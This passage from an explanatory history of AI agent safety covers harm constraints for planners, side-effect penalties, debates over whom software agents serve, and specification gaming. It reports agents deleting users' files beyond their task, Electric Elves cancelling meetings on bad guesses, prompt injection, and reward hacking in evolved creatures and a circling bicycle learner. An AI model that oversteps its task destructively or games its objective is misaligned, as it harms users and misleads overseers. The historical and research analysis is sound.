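| Disavow | Ignore the effect, because it was already true at the start | No, because paper.tex existed at the start |
| Confront | Prevent the condition under which the action has the harmful effect | No, because the command deletes the file under all conditions |
| Evade | Keep the constraint true in some other way | Yes, by copying paper.tex to tape first |
| Refuse | Drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal | Yes, for example by deleting a file that is already on tape |

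If the planner chooses to evade, it adds the subgoal of having paper.tex on tape. It puts an archiving action before the deletion and checks that action against the constraints too. The resulting plan frees the space without losing the document. On a computer with no tape drive, the planner would have to rule out deleting paper.tex and consider other files. If every way of freeing enough space would destroy something that has no backup, the softbot has to refuse the user's request.

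The check itself is quick. Comparing an action that has $e$ effects with a constraint that has $c$ parts takes time proportional to $e \times c$, written $O(ec)$. An action with five effects and a constraint with two parts would need about ten comparisons. The effect of the constraints on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing dangerous actions leaves fewer possibilities to explore, which may save time. But the planner may also have to search much deeper to find a safe plan, and it might never stop.

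The planner deals with tidiness only after it has a safe plan for the goal. It then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan would make, and abandons any of these goals it can't achieve. This can leave a mess that the agent could have avoided, because the planner may have picked a messy method when a clean one was available. Weld and Etzioni hadn't run into this problem in the cases they investigated. They thought this was because most actions are easy to reverse, at least on computers and in kitchens.

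### What the method takes for granted

The guarantee assumes that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has exactly the effects listed in its description. These assumptions were standard in planning research at the time, but an ordinary office computer violates all three. For example, someone might add a page to paper.tex after the softbot has copied the file to tape but before it deletes the original. The softbot would then destroy a page of work without breaking the constraint.

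Even if all the assumptions held, a designer would still have to list what counts as harm, and could misstate a constraint as easily as a goal. The constraint about tape protects files from deletion, but it doesn't stop the softbot from emailing a confidential file to the whole company. A constraint can also be too broad. This one treats a temporary file that any program could recreate just like an unfinished thesis, so the softbot would have to archive the temporary file before deleting it.

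The method is still an improvement, because a constraint the user writes once applies to every later order. The user doesn't have to remember to add "but don't delete my thesis" to each one.

Weld and Etzioni didn't claim to have found the right way to represent harm, and wrote that their work raised more questions than it answered. One question was how many resources an agent may use. Wasting them is a kind of harm, but finding the plan that uses the least may again require the agent to examine every plan. They also asked how to handle trade-offs without a computationally demanding utility function, and how an agent's safety relates to the safety of software in general. They considered the most important question to be how to drop the assumptions that the agent has complete knowledge and that only the agent changes the world.

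Weld and Etzioni had left out the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through its inaction. They noted that computers already tried to prevent harm in a primitive way when they asked users whether they really wanted to delete all their files. Extending the constraints to cover other people's actions would be simple to write down, but it would work badly. An agent that doesn't know what a user is trying to do might tidy up while the user is still working. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying, too.

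### Agents that learn, and the people who deploy them

An agent that learns is harder to keep safe, because its behaviour may change after its designers have tested it. Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory answered the "call to arms" for agents that learn in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). She considered the First Law far too general to program and replaced it with specific properties that a computer could test, such as "Never delete a user's file."

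In Gordon's scheme, an agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. Before the agent starts work, a program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach and checks that the required property always holds. The program checks again whenever learning changes the plan. If the new plan fails, the agent repairs it or tries a different change.

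Checking everything again can take too long for an agent that has to act quickly. In one set of tests, three agents with 45 states each shared a combined plan, and a full check of one type of property took about 48 minutes. Gordon proved that some changes, such as removing one of an agent's options, can never break certain properties that already hold, so those properties don't need to be checked again. For other changes, Gordon wrote programs that checked only what the change could have affected. The quickest took six millionths of a second, about half a billion times faster than the full check. A third of its verdicts were false alarms for plans built from 25-state agents, and half were false alarms for the larger plans. A false alarm means the agent misses a useful change, but it doesn't make the agent less safe.

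Gordon left the repair of failed plans for later research. People would still have to choose which properties to check, and the model checker can only check a plan whose states it can search. This last limit is serious now, because leading AI agents run on neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can search everything such a network might do.

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, an expert on how people work with automated systems, criticised Asimov's laws for making the robot responsible for safety. Legally, however, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. Robots of the time couldn't reliably recognise human beings, let alone foresee what would hurt them.

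Murphy and Woods proposed three replacements for Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first says that people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and those working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second says that a robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles. The third lets a robot protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly when someone else needs to take charge.

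Under the first of these rules, an office that gave a softbot permission to delete files would share the blame if it deleted someone's thesis. The rule is a fair correction to Asimov and is compatible with Weld and Etzioni's approach, since a careful employer might well insist on a softbot that checks its plans. But the professional standards would still have to define harm.

### Side effects

Machine-learning researchers returned to the problem in 2016 under the name "negative side effects". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because it is rewarded only for moving the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage a wall or short out an electrical socket, and nobody can list every such accident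 in advance. Amodei and colleagues mentioned Weld and Etzioni in a single sentence near the end, so they may well have reached the problem independently.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sought to avoid listing everything an agent must not disturb, and one of its ideas was a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the present state is from the starting state and takes away more reward as the distance grows. This works like a dont-disturb constraint on everything, except that the agent can weigh it against its goal. Weld and Etzioni could use the starting state for comparison because they had assumed that only the agent changes anything. In a room with people in it, a robot with this penalty would have a reason to stop them from moving things.

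The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, which it may drop if it suddenly stops. The result also depends on how the designer measures change, because a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing. Another idea was to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings, but that might lead it to smash a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

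*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a test for side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse, in which simple agents move about on a grid. Two standard learning algorithms did well on the reward they could see but failed on side effects, as the researchers had expected, because neither algorithm had a way to avoid them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggested giving an agent extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. An agent that deleted a document would then lose some of this reward, because nobody could edit or print the document any more. The method doesn't need a list of harms, but someone has to decide which future tasks matter and how much.

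*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, concluded that to avoid side effects, an agent must understand the value of everything around it in relation to its goal. This is demanding, but current AI systems come much closer to it than a planner did in 1994. For example, a language model can predict, without being told, that a professor would be upset to lose a year of lecture notes.

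### Agents that delete their users' files

Knowing this hasn't always prevented harm. On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude admitted that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". Baude recovered them from Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps earlier versions of files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that nobody has disclosed which version of Claude Baude used or how it had access to his files, so the cause remains unclear.

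The loss is very similar to the one in Weld and Etzioni's example, but the cause was probably different. Deleting files is one way to free disk space, but it doesn't help with renumbering pages, so this was more likely an error than a misstated goal. The constraint about backup tape might not have prevented the deletion. Dropbox served as the backup, so by Weld and Etzioni's definition the deletion was safe and merely untidy. A restore constraint would have required Claude to put the files back, which Baude had to do himself.

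In another case, from September 2026, a developer explicitly told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to modify only a test copy of a project and not to touch the original. This is a dont-disturb constraint in plain English. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Cross attributes this to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another, which led the agent to treat the original files as part of the copy. Nobody has independently verified the story. If it is accurate, the agent had the right constraint but lacked the complete knowledge that Weld and Etzioni assumed.

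Cross recommends giving an agent write access only to the files a task requires, and keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. Like Murphy and Woods's first rule, this makes the people who deploy the agent responsible for safety. It might also have helped in the case described in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, where the agent had access to the production server. Limited access would almost certainly have saved Baude's syllabus, because an agent doesn't need to be able to change a syllabus to renumber the pages of old notes. It would help less with the softbot of 1994, which might not be able to free any disk space without permission to delete files.

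## Would a software assistant serve its user or someone else?

Weld and Etzioni wrote their constraints for a softbot that worked only for the person giving it orders. A commercial assistant may not serve only its user, because the company that builds and runs it has to make money from it. This became a practical worry in the mid-1990s, when researchers and software companies were developing programs to sort people's mail, arrange their meetings and do their shopping.

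### An assistant that learns by watching

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory was one of the best-known advocates of these programs. She thought people would soon have more to do on their computers than they could manage by direct manipulation, the usual way of working, in which the user has to start every task. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described an agent that learns its user's habits, as a new personal assistant would.

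Some earlier researchers had users write their own rules for sorting mail, which took more effort and insight than most people could give. Others gave the program a lot of expert knowledge, which took engineers a long time to enter and didn't adapt to anyone's habits. Maes and Kozierok's agent began with very little knowledge and copied its user. This could work only if the user did the same things repeatedly, and it was worth the trouble only if users differed in how they did them.

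Their mail agent worked in four steps:

1. Each time the user dealt with a message, the agent stored the action along with features of the message, such as the sender and the words in the subject line.
2. When a new message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from every stored one. Features that had predicted the user's actions well in the past counted for more.
3. It took the closest few cases, say five, and gave each action a score by adding up $1/d$ for every case in which the user had taken that action, where $d$ is the distance. The action with the highest score became its prediction.
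4. It calculated how confident it was in the prediction.

The formula for confidence was:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{predicted}}/n_{\text{predicted}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right) \times \frac{n_{\text{total}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of cases the agent consults. $d_{\text{predicted}}$ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the closest case with any other action. $n_{\text{predicted}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of cases of each kind within a maximum distance, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is their sum. The second factor keeps confidence low when the agent has seen few similar messages.

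Suppose all five cases are close enough to count. The user saved the message in a folder in four of them, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and deleted it in the fifth, at a distance of 0.6. The agent's confidence that the user will save the new message is then (1 − 0.05/0.6) × 5/5, or about 0.92. If only the nearest case of each kind counts, confidence falls to (1 − 0.2/0.6) × 2/5, or about 0.27.

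The user sets two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests an action and waits for an answer. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and records the action in a report. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the agent would save the message in the first example without asking and make no suggestion in the second.

Maes and Kozierok hoped that trust would grow along with the agent's ability. A new user would see few suggestions and could learn how the agent made its choices before it did much on its own. The agent could also explain a suggestion by pointing to a similar case in which the user had done the same thing. In an article the following year, Maes added that an agent could learn by "asking other agents for advice", in the wording of *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes.

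In this scheme, confidence is about what the user would do, which isn't always what the user would want. If someone never opens letters from the tax office, the agent will learn to file them away unread with high confidence. The formula also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Maes and Kozierok partly dealt with this by letting users set a separate threshold for each kind of action, so a careful person could require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse.

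The evidence that the agents worked was preliminary. Seven meeting-scheduling agents handled several months' worth of invitations for simulated users. The agents eventually made mostly correct predictions, and they had low confidence in nearly all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent.

### Shneiderman and Norman on control

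Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", thought people should stay in control of their computers and responsible for what they did with them. He debated Maes twice in 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman wanted instead to show people far more information and let them explore it. One of his programs displayed the records of 4,700 young offenders as points on a chart, with age along one axis and the number of days until a decision on treatment along the other. Many points were well above the official limit of 25 days. Some also formed unexpected lines, which turned out to be groups of people arrested together in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person spots in a tenth of a second.

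Maes replied that nobody could lay out the whole World Wide Web on a chart like that, and that most of its users had no training. She also argued that people may not want to do a job even with perfect tools. She wouldn't repair her own car however good its controls were, and was happy to let a mechanic decide the details.

The mechanic is a good example of delegation but an awkward one for Maes's case, since garages are notorious for selling people repairs they don't need. A customer who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. Maes proposed to deal with mistakes by using agents for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a web page. This works less well when an agent's loyalty is divided, because a thousand slightly slanted suggestions can make a seller a lot of money without any one of them looking like a mistake.

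One of her own projects, Kasbah, shows how the problem could arise. In this online marketplace at MIT, a student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask for $12 at first and go no lower than $9. The agent then haggled with other agents. Whoever ran such a marketplace could know every seller's lowest price, and a commercial operator might be tempted to use it.

Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the debate's title suggests. Shneiderman accepted that a program could adapt to its user "below the table" as long as what the user saw stayed predictable, and Maes agreed that users must be able to understand and bypass their agents. They still differed over the word "agent". Shneiderman thought it encouraged people to blame the computer when a programmer or an operator was at fault. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but didn't see why this problem was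 special to agents. In a 1995 interview, quoted in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* (Rogers), she had expected disputes over who was responsible when an agent bought something its user didn't want.

Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied how people use everyday technology, took a middle position in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, an essay first published in 1994 (Norman, 1997). He argued that agents needed both technical safeguards and a way to reassure people. An agent should ask permission before doing anything expensive, keep private matters private, and let its user trace what it had done and undo it. He expected people to want a full report of the agent's actions at first and to find such reports annoying once they trusted it. But he thought they would always want to be able to get one, just as they check bank statements that are nearly always right.

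Norman had seen a demonstration of an agent that worked for someone other than the person using the computer. It arrived in an email message, asked permission to search the recipient's address book, and sent what it found back to the sender. This agent was harmless, but Norman pointed out that another might ask permission for one thing and do something else. His remedy was to make people feel in control of their agents, but a company can create that feeling more cheaply than it can give people control, and it may stop there.

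### Lanier's "counter-agent agencies"

Jaron Lanier, who attacked cybernetic totalism in 2000, had called the idea of software agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation* (Lanier, 1995). He mainly objected to their effect on users. He argued that people would defer to a program because its makers called it smart, and would begin to treat it like a person. The program would represent them with a crude model of their interests, and they would gradually limit themselves to what fit the model. The agent would then appear to understand them well, partly because they had become simpler.

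Lanier's evidence was anecdotal. He told readers to watch anyone using the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer, and see how they contorted themselves to take simple notes. But his argument reveals a gap in Maes and Kozierok's test. If an agent's predictions improve over several months, it may have learned the user's tastes, or those tastes may have shifted towards its suggestions. The simulated users had no tastes that could shift, so the test couldn't show how often people's tastes would.

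Maes answered in the debate that agents might well leave people ignorant of some things, as relying on mechanics leaves them ignorant of cars, but that this freed them to learn something else. That is a good reply to a complaint about lost skills, but Lanier was more worried about people's tastes and their idea of themselves, which they can't delegate.

His second complaint was that if people saw the world through their agents, advertisers would put their effort into influencing the agents, "through bribing, hacking, whatever". In *My Problem with Agents* (Lanier), an essay for *Wired*, he predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies". These agencies would find out how agents worked and design material to attract them, as flowers attract bees. Ordinary people wouldn't have this information, so agents would pass over whatever they published.

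Much of this happened within a few years, though more to search engines than to personal agents. An industry grew up to study how search engines rank pages and to push its clients' pages up the list. Lanier hadn't foreseen this. He recommended using the search engine AltaVista as the honest alternative to an agent. But like an agent, a search engine determines what people see first, by rules they can't inspect.

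His remedy was to let users see and edit what the program knows about them. He thought this would turn an agent back into an ordinary tool, because he defined an agent as a program whose user is willing not to look inside. Maes also wanted users to have access to that information, so on this point they disagreed mainly about what to call the result.

### Whose values does a program carry?

Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, studied programs that already favoured some people over others. In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), they called a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly. They separated three kinds of bias by where each comes from:

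| Kind of bias | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Attitudes that designers or society already hold | A loan program marks down applicants from "undesirable" neighbourhoods |
| Technical | Limits of the equipment or method | A small screen shows only the first few of many options |
| Emergent | People using the system in a setting its designers didn't expect | A cash machine relies on written instructions in an area where many people can't read |

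Their main case was airline booking. In the 1980s most US travel agents found flights through Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, or Apollo, which belonged to United. Both systems favoured journeys on a single airline. If a traveller flew from Phoenix to New York on American and then needed a flight to London, the system would rank American's London flight above an equally convenient one on British Airways. Foreign airlines had few flights within the United States, so this preference regularly put them at a disadvantage.

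The screen made this worse because it showed between two and five flights at a time, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. An airline with a slight disadvantage in the ranking could therefore lose most of its chance of a sale.

Airline reservation systems are a clear case of divided loyalty. They gave correct times and fares, and travel agents found them very useful. But Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, told Congress in 1983 that displaying his company's flights first was the competitive reason for building Sabre, its reservation system. A preference for a single airline is also easy to defend, because many travellers want to avoid changing airlines. This makes the bias hard for a user to detect, since an honest adviser might have produced a similar list.

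Friedman and Nissenbaum then considered the user's side in *User Autonomy* (1996), which described a colleague, "Jim", who was delighted with his new office videoconferencing system until the first call ended. Neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he couldn't tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He taped an index card over the lens as a flap and sewed a small felt bag for the microphone.

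Until then, researchers had judged agents mainly by qualities such as competence, efficiency and reliability. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed adding user autonomy, people's ability to act on their own decisions and pursue their own goals. A workshop report adapted from their earlier work, *User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998), explains four ways a system can undermine autonomy. The system may lack something the user needs, such as Jim's off switch, or be too complicated to use. It may hide how it works, or its makers may misdescribe what it does.

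Hidden workings are the most serious of these for learning agents. Friedman described a mail filter that deletes messages without telling the user on what basis. She credited some researchers with having their agents explain a choice by pointing to a similar case, but thought this didn't go far enough because the rules stayed hidden. That criticism is only partly fair to Maes and Kozierok, because their agent had no general rules to reveal. But it did have numerical weights for each feature, and a user who saw only the similar case wouldn't know if the agent had relied almost entirely on the sender's name.

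Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, thought explanations would be of little use if people couldn't change the program. In "Can You Trust Your Computer?" (2002), he began with the question "Who should your computer take its orders from?" He was criticizing "trusted computing", a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to put a chip with secret cryptographic keys in every personal computer. Programs could use the chip to check what else was running and refuse to open a film or a document unless its publisher approved. The computer's owner wouldn't have the keys and so couldn't override these restrictions. Stallman called the plan "treacherous computing". He warned that a company could make its employees' emails unreadable after two weeks, which could remove the evidence that a manager had given an illegal order.

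The same chip can protect the owner, for example by refusing to start the computer if a criminal has tampered with its software. Whether it betrays the owner depends on who controls its cryptographic keys. Microsoft never released its plan in the form Stallman feared, but Amazon illustrated his point in 2009, when it remotely deleted certain editions of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the Kindle readers of people who had paid for them, after finding that the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon refunded the customers and later apologised.

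### What the Electric Elves did to their users

Starting in June 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California had software agents handle some of their everyday work tasks. In this project, Electric Elves, each person had an assistant named Friday that tracked where they were, rescheduled their meetings and volunteered them to give talks. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe described the project's safeguards the following year in "Revisiting Asimov's First Law", which they presented as a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

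The first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers when to act alone and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply in time, it went ahead with its best guess. The team reported several failures:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
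- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The agents had drawn overly broad rules from a handful of examples, and the time limit then made them act on bad guesses. Their method also ignored how much damage a wrong guess would do. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of two actions, so that a single confidence threshold would treat them alike. Misfiling a message would cause its user 1 unit of trouble, wrongly cancelling the director's meeting would cause 100, and asking a question causes 2. Acting without asking would cause an expected 0.1 units of trouble for the message and 10 for the meeting, so the agent should file the message itself and ask about the meeting.

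The repeated postponements had a different cause. The agent applied its learned rule correctly, and each delay was reasonable for a user who was running slightly late, but it didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else who was waiting. A human secretary would have worried about annoying them.

Pynadath and Tambe replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and how good or bad it would be. The agent chose the course of action with the best expected outcome over time, taking into account how bad it would be to interrupt its user or keep colleagues waiting. It could now ask a question, wait, or postpone the meeting briefly to gain time, and would cancel only as a last resort.

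Users could also add constraints that forbade or required a particular action or situation. Tambe could, for example, forbid his agent to cancel any meeting with the director. The agent had to obey these constraints before it weighed any disadvantages, and Pynadath and Tambe proved that their method would enforce them. Like the guarantee for Weld and Etzioni's planner, the proof holds only if the agent's model of the world is accurate.

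Most of these failures were errors. Conditions for loyalty were about as favourable as they could be, because the people who used the Elves had also designed them, could read the code, and had no advertisers to please.

### Loyalty in 2025 and 2026

Shneiderman said in 1997 that talking to computers in ordinary language had not been a success and that human-like interfaces were not the future. More than a billion people now use assistants that work this way. Few can inspect how their assistant works, and most depend on the company that runs it.

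The companies now publish documents about whom their models should obey. Earlier editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules came first, then the instructions of the developer who had built a product on the model, then the user's. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their customers but not turn it against those customers.

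The companies answer Stallman's question more openly than Sabre's owners did, by saying that the user doesn't come first. There are good reasons for some of this. Nobody should want an assistant that would help any user build a bomb, and a shop has a legitimate interest in a chatbot that sticks to its own products. But the documents state only what the companies intend, and users can't easily check whether commercial interests influence a model's recommendations. The question became more pressing in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to keep them separate from the answers.

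Lanier's prediction about third parties has held up well. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if its user had written them. This is close to what Norman feared from email in 1994. Sellers can also influence agents without hidden instructions. In 2025 researchers at Columbia and Yale had AI agents shop in a simulated online store. Sellers had learned from Sabre that appearing on the first screen influenced people's choices, and in this experiment a product's position on the page also changed what the agents bought. Small changes to a product's description sometimes raised its share of sales considerably.

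An assistant could resist all of this and still leave people worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings in which people shared a limited resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Friday's 50 postponements were a small example, since an agent that serves one person has little reason to consider the burden on others. A single agent for everyone would avoid that problem, but whoever controlled it would be in the position American Airlines once held with Sabre. The result comes from simulations, though, and people who share an office or a fishery often agree on rules their agents could follow.

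## What had experiments of the 1990s shown about programs that follow a goal too literally?

A software assistant built to serve its user can still do the wrong thing if the person who set its goal described the task badly. Researchers in the 1990s saw this happen in programs that learned or evolved. They chose how to score a program's behaviour, then had a computer search for the behaviour that scored best. Some searches found ways to score well without doing what the researchers wanted, which people now call reward hacking.

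In digital evolution, a computer starts with a population of random designs and scores each one with a "fitness function". It copies the best designs with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to breeding from the fastest horses. But a horse breeder can notice that a fast horse has bad knees and leave it out, while a fitness function counts only what its author thought to measure.

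### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims published work on simulated creatures that evolved to walk, swim and jump. Each creature had a body of jointed blocks and a small "brain" that controlled the force at each joint. Both the body and the brain could change from one generation to the next. Sims typically used a population of 300, of which a fifth survived each generation, and the most successful creatures had the most offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a computer with 32 processors.

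To get walking creatures, Sims scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs, or for bodies that moved like snakes. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, recount that his first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body picks up speed as it falls, and some creatures somersaulted to keep going. Sims solved this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle power until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so that any creature that was going to fall over had done so before he measured its speed.

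Other creatures exploited faults in the simulator. Its original method of calculating movement was accurate enough at ordinary speeds but built up errors when something moved very fast. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies gained free energy from these errors and swam impossibly fast. Some of the jumpers knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a bug in the collision software and threw them into the air.

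Falling over resulted from a misstated goal, because the simulated physics was correct but the score rewarded the wrong thing. The twitching started with an error in the simulated physics, which selection amplified. Creatures that happened to benefit from the error had more offspring, and their descendants took over the population. Sims concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. An evolutionary search can find early on a fault that an ordinary user would rarely encounter.

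Sims did anticipate some loopholes. He scored swimmers by their greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles earned little. He also gave more weight to their speed late in the test, so that one good push at the start wasn't enough.

### Other cases from the 1990s

Researchers usually fixed failures like these without publishing them, so the stories spread mostly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for such stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, several from the 1990s.

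In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value didn't fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress, though the same software would presumably have torn a real aircraft apart.

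In the same year, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on a board with no edges. One entry was an evolved neural network that opened with a move extremely far away. When the opposing programs tried to expand their record of the board to include that move, they ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, using a real chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature, and nothing in the score had required it to work anywhere else. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit.

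Some surprising results were good ones. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a point in mid-air, and found that learning took five times as long as before. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, but the arm was still reaching its targets by whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot. Professional designers had told Peter Bentley that evolution could never invent even a table. He scored designs separately for a flat top, stability under a load and low weight, and one of the resulting tables was still in use almost twenty years later. A score can work well when a designer can list what matters, as with a table.

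When a designer closes one loophole, the search may find another. Peter Krčah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung their foot high into the air.

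The collection shows that the problem arose separately in many laboratories, with different software and different tasks. It can't show how often the problem arises, because its editors chose the best stories and people whose experiments went as planned had none to submit.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning also depends on a score, but one program improves through its own experience instead of having descendants. It takes an action, receives a reward, and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward in the long run. Moravec's imaginary kitchen robot worked in this way. The program tries to maximise the total

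$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, a program with $\gamma$ at 0 cares only about the next reward, and it becomes more far-sighted as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At 0.99, the hundredth reward from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

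In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. A beginner that steers at random falls off long before it gets there, so a reward for arriving would teach it nothing. They therefore added smaller rewards along the way, a method called shaping. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals in small steps in the 1930s.

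In their early experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because each lap earned reward on the way towards the goal and lost none on the way back. Klassen's 2016 lecture on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

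Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned about this in general terms in their textbook on reinforcement learning, also published in 1998. In their chess example, summarised in a reader's notes called *Goals and Rewards*, the program should get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If it also gets points for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

The advice is sound, but it makes learning harder. A program that starts with random moves receives one number at the end of a long game and has to learn from it which moves were good. Designers add rewards for subgoals to give the program more help.

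### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how to give this kind of help safely. The designer assigns every state of the world $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the program moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

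$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem says that whatever behaviour is best with the bonus is also best without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up all the bonuses along any path, discounting the later ones:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except that of the starting state $s_0$ is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. (If the path ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. If it never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer.) The total bonus depends only on where the program starts, so it can't make one course of action better than another.

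Suppose a learner starts three steps from a goal that is worth 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The designer adds a simple bonus of 1 for each step closer and nothing for a step back. The learner can then go back and forth between distances 3 and 2 forever, earning 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. That is worth

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 50$$

Walking straight to the goal is worth only about 13, including the bonuses. The goal reward would have to be about 49 for finishing to be the better choice.

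If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step from distance 3 to 2 earns $0.99 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.02$, and a step back earns $0.99 \times (-3) + 2 = -0.97$. The second step's bonus is discounted once, so each lap earns $1.02 - 0.99 \times 0.97$, or about 0.06. With later laps discounted too, repeating them forever earns exactly 3, which is minus the potential of the starting state. The table compares this with the discounted totals for two other courses of action.

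| What the learner does | Total from the simple bonus | Total from the potential-based bonus | Value of the goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back and forth forever | 50.25 | 3.00 | 0 |
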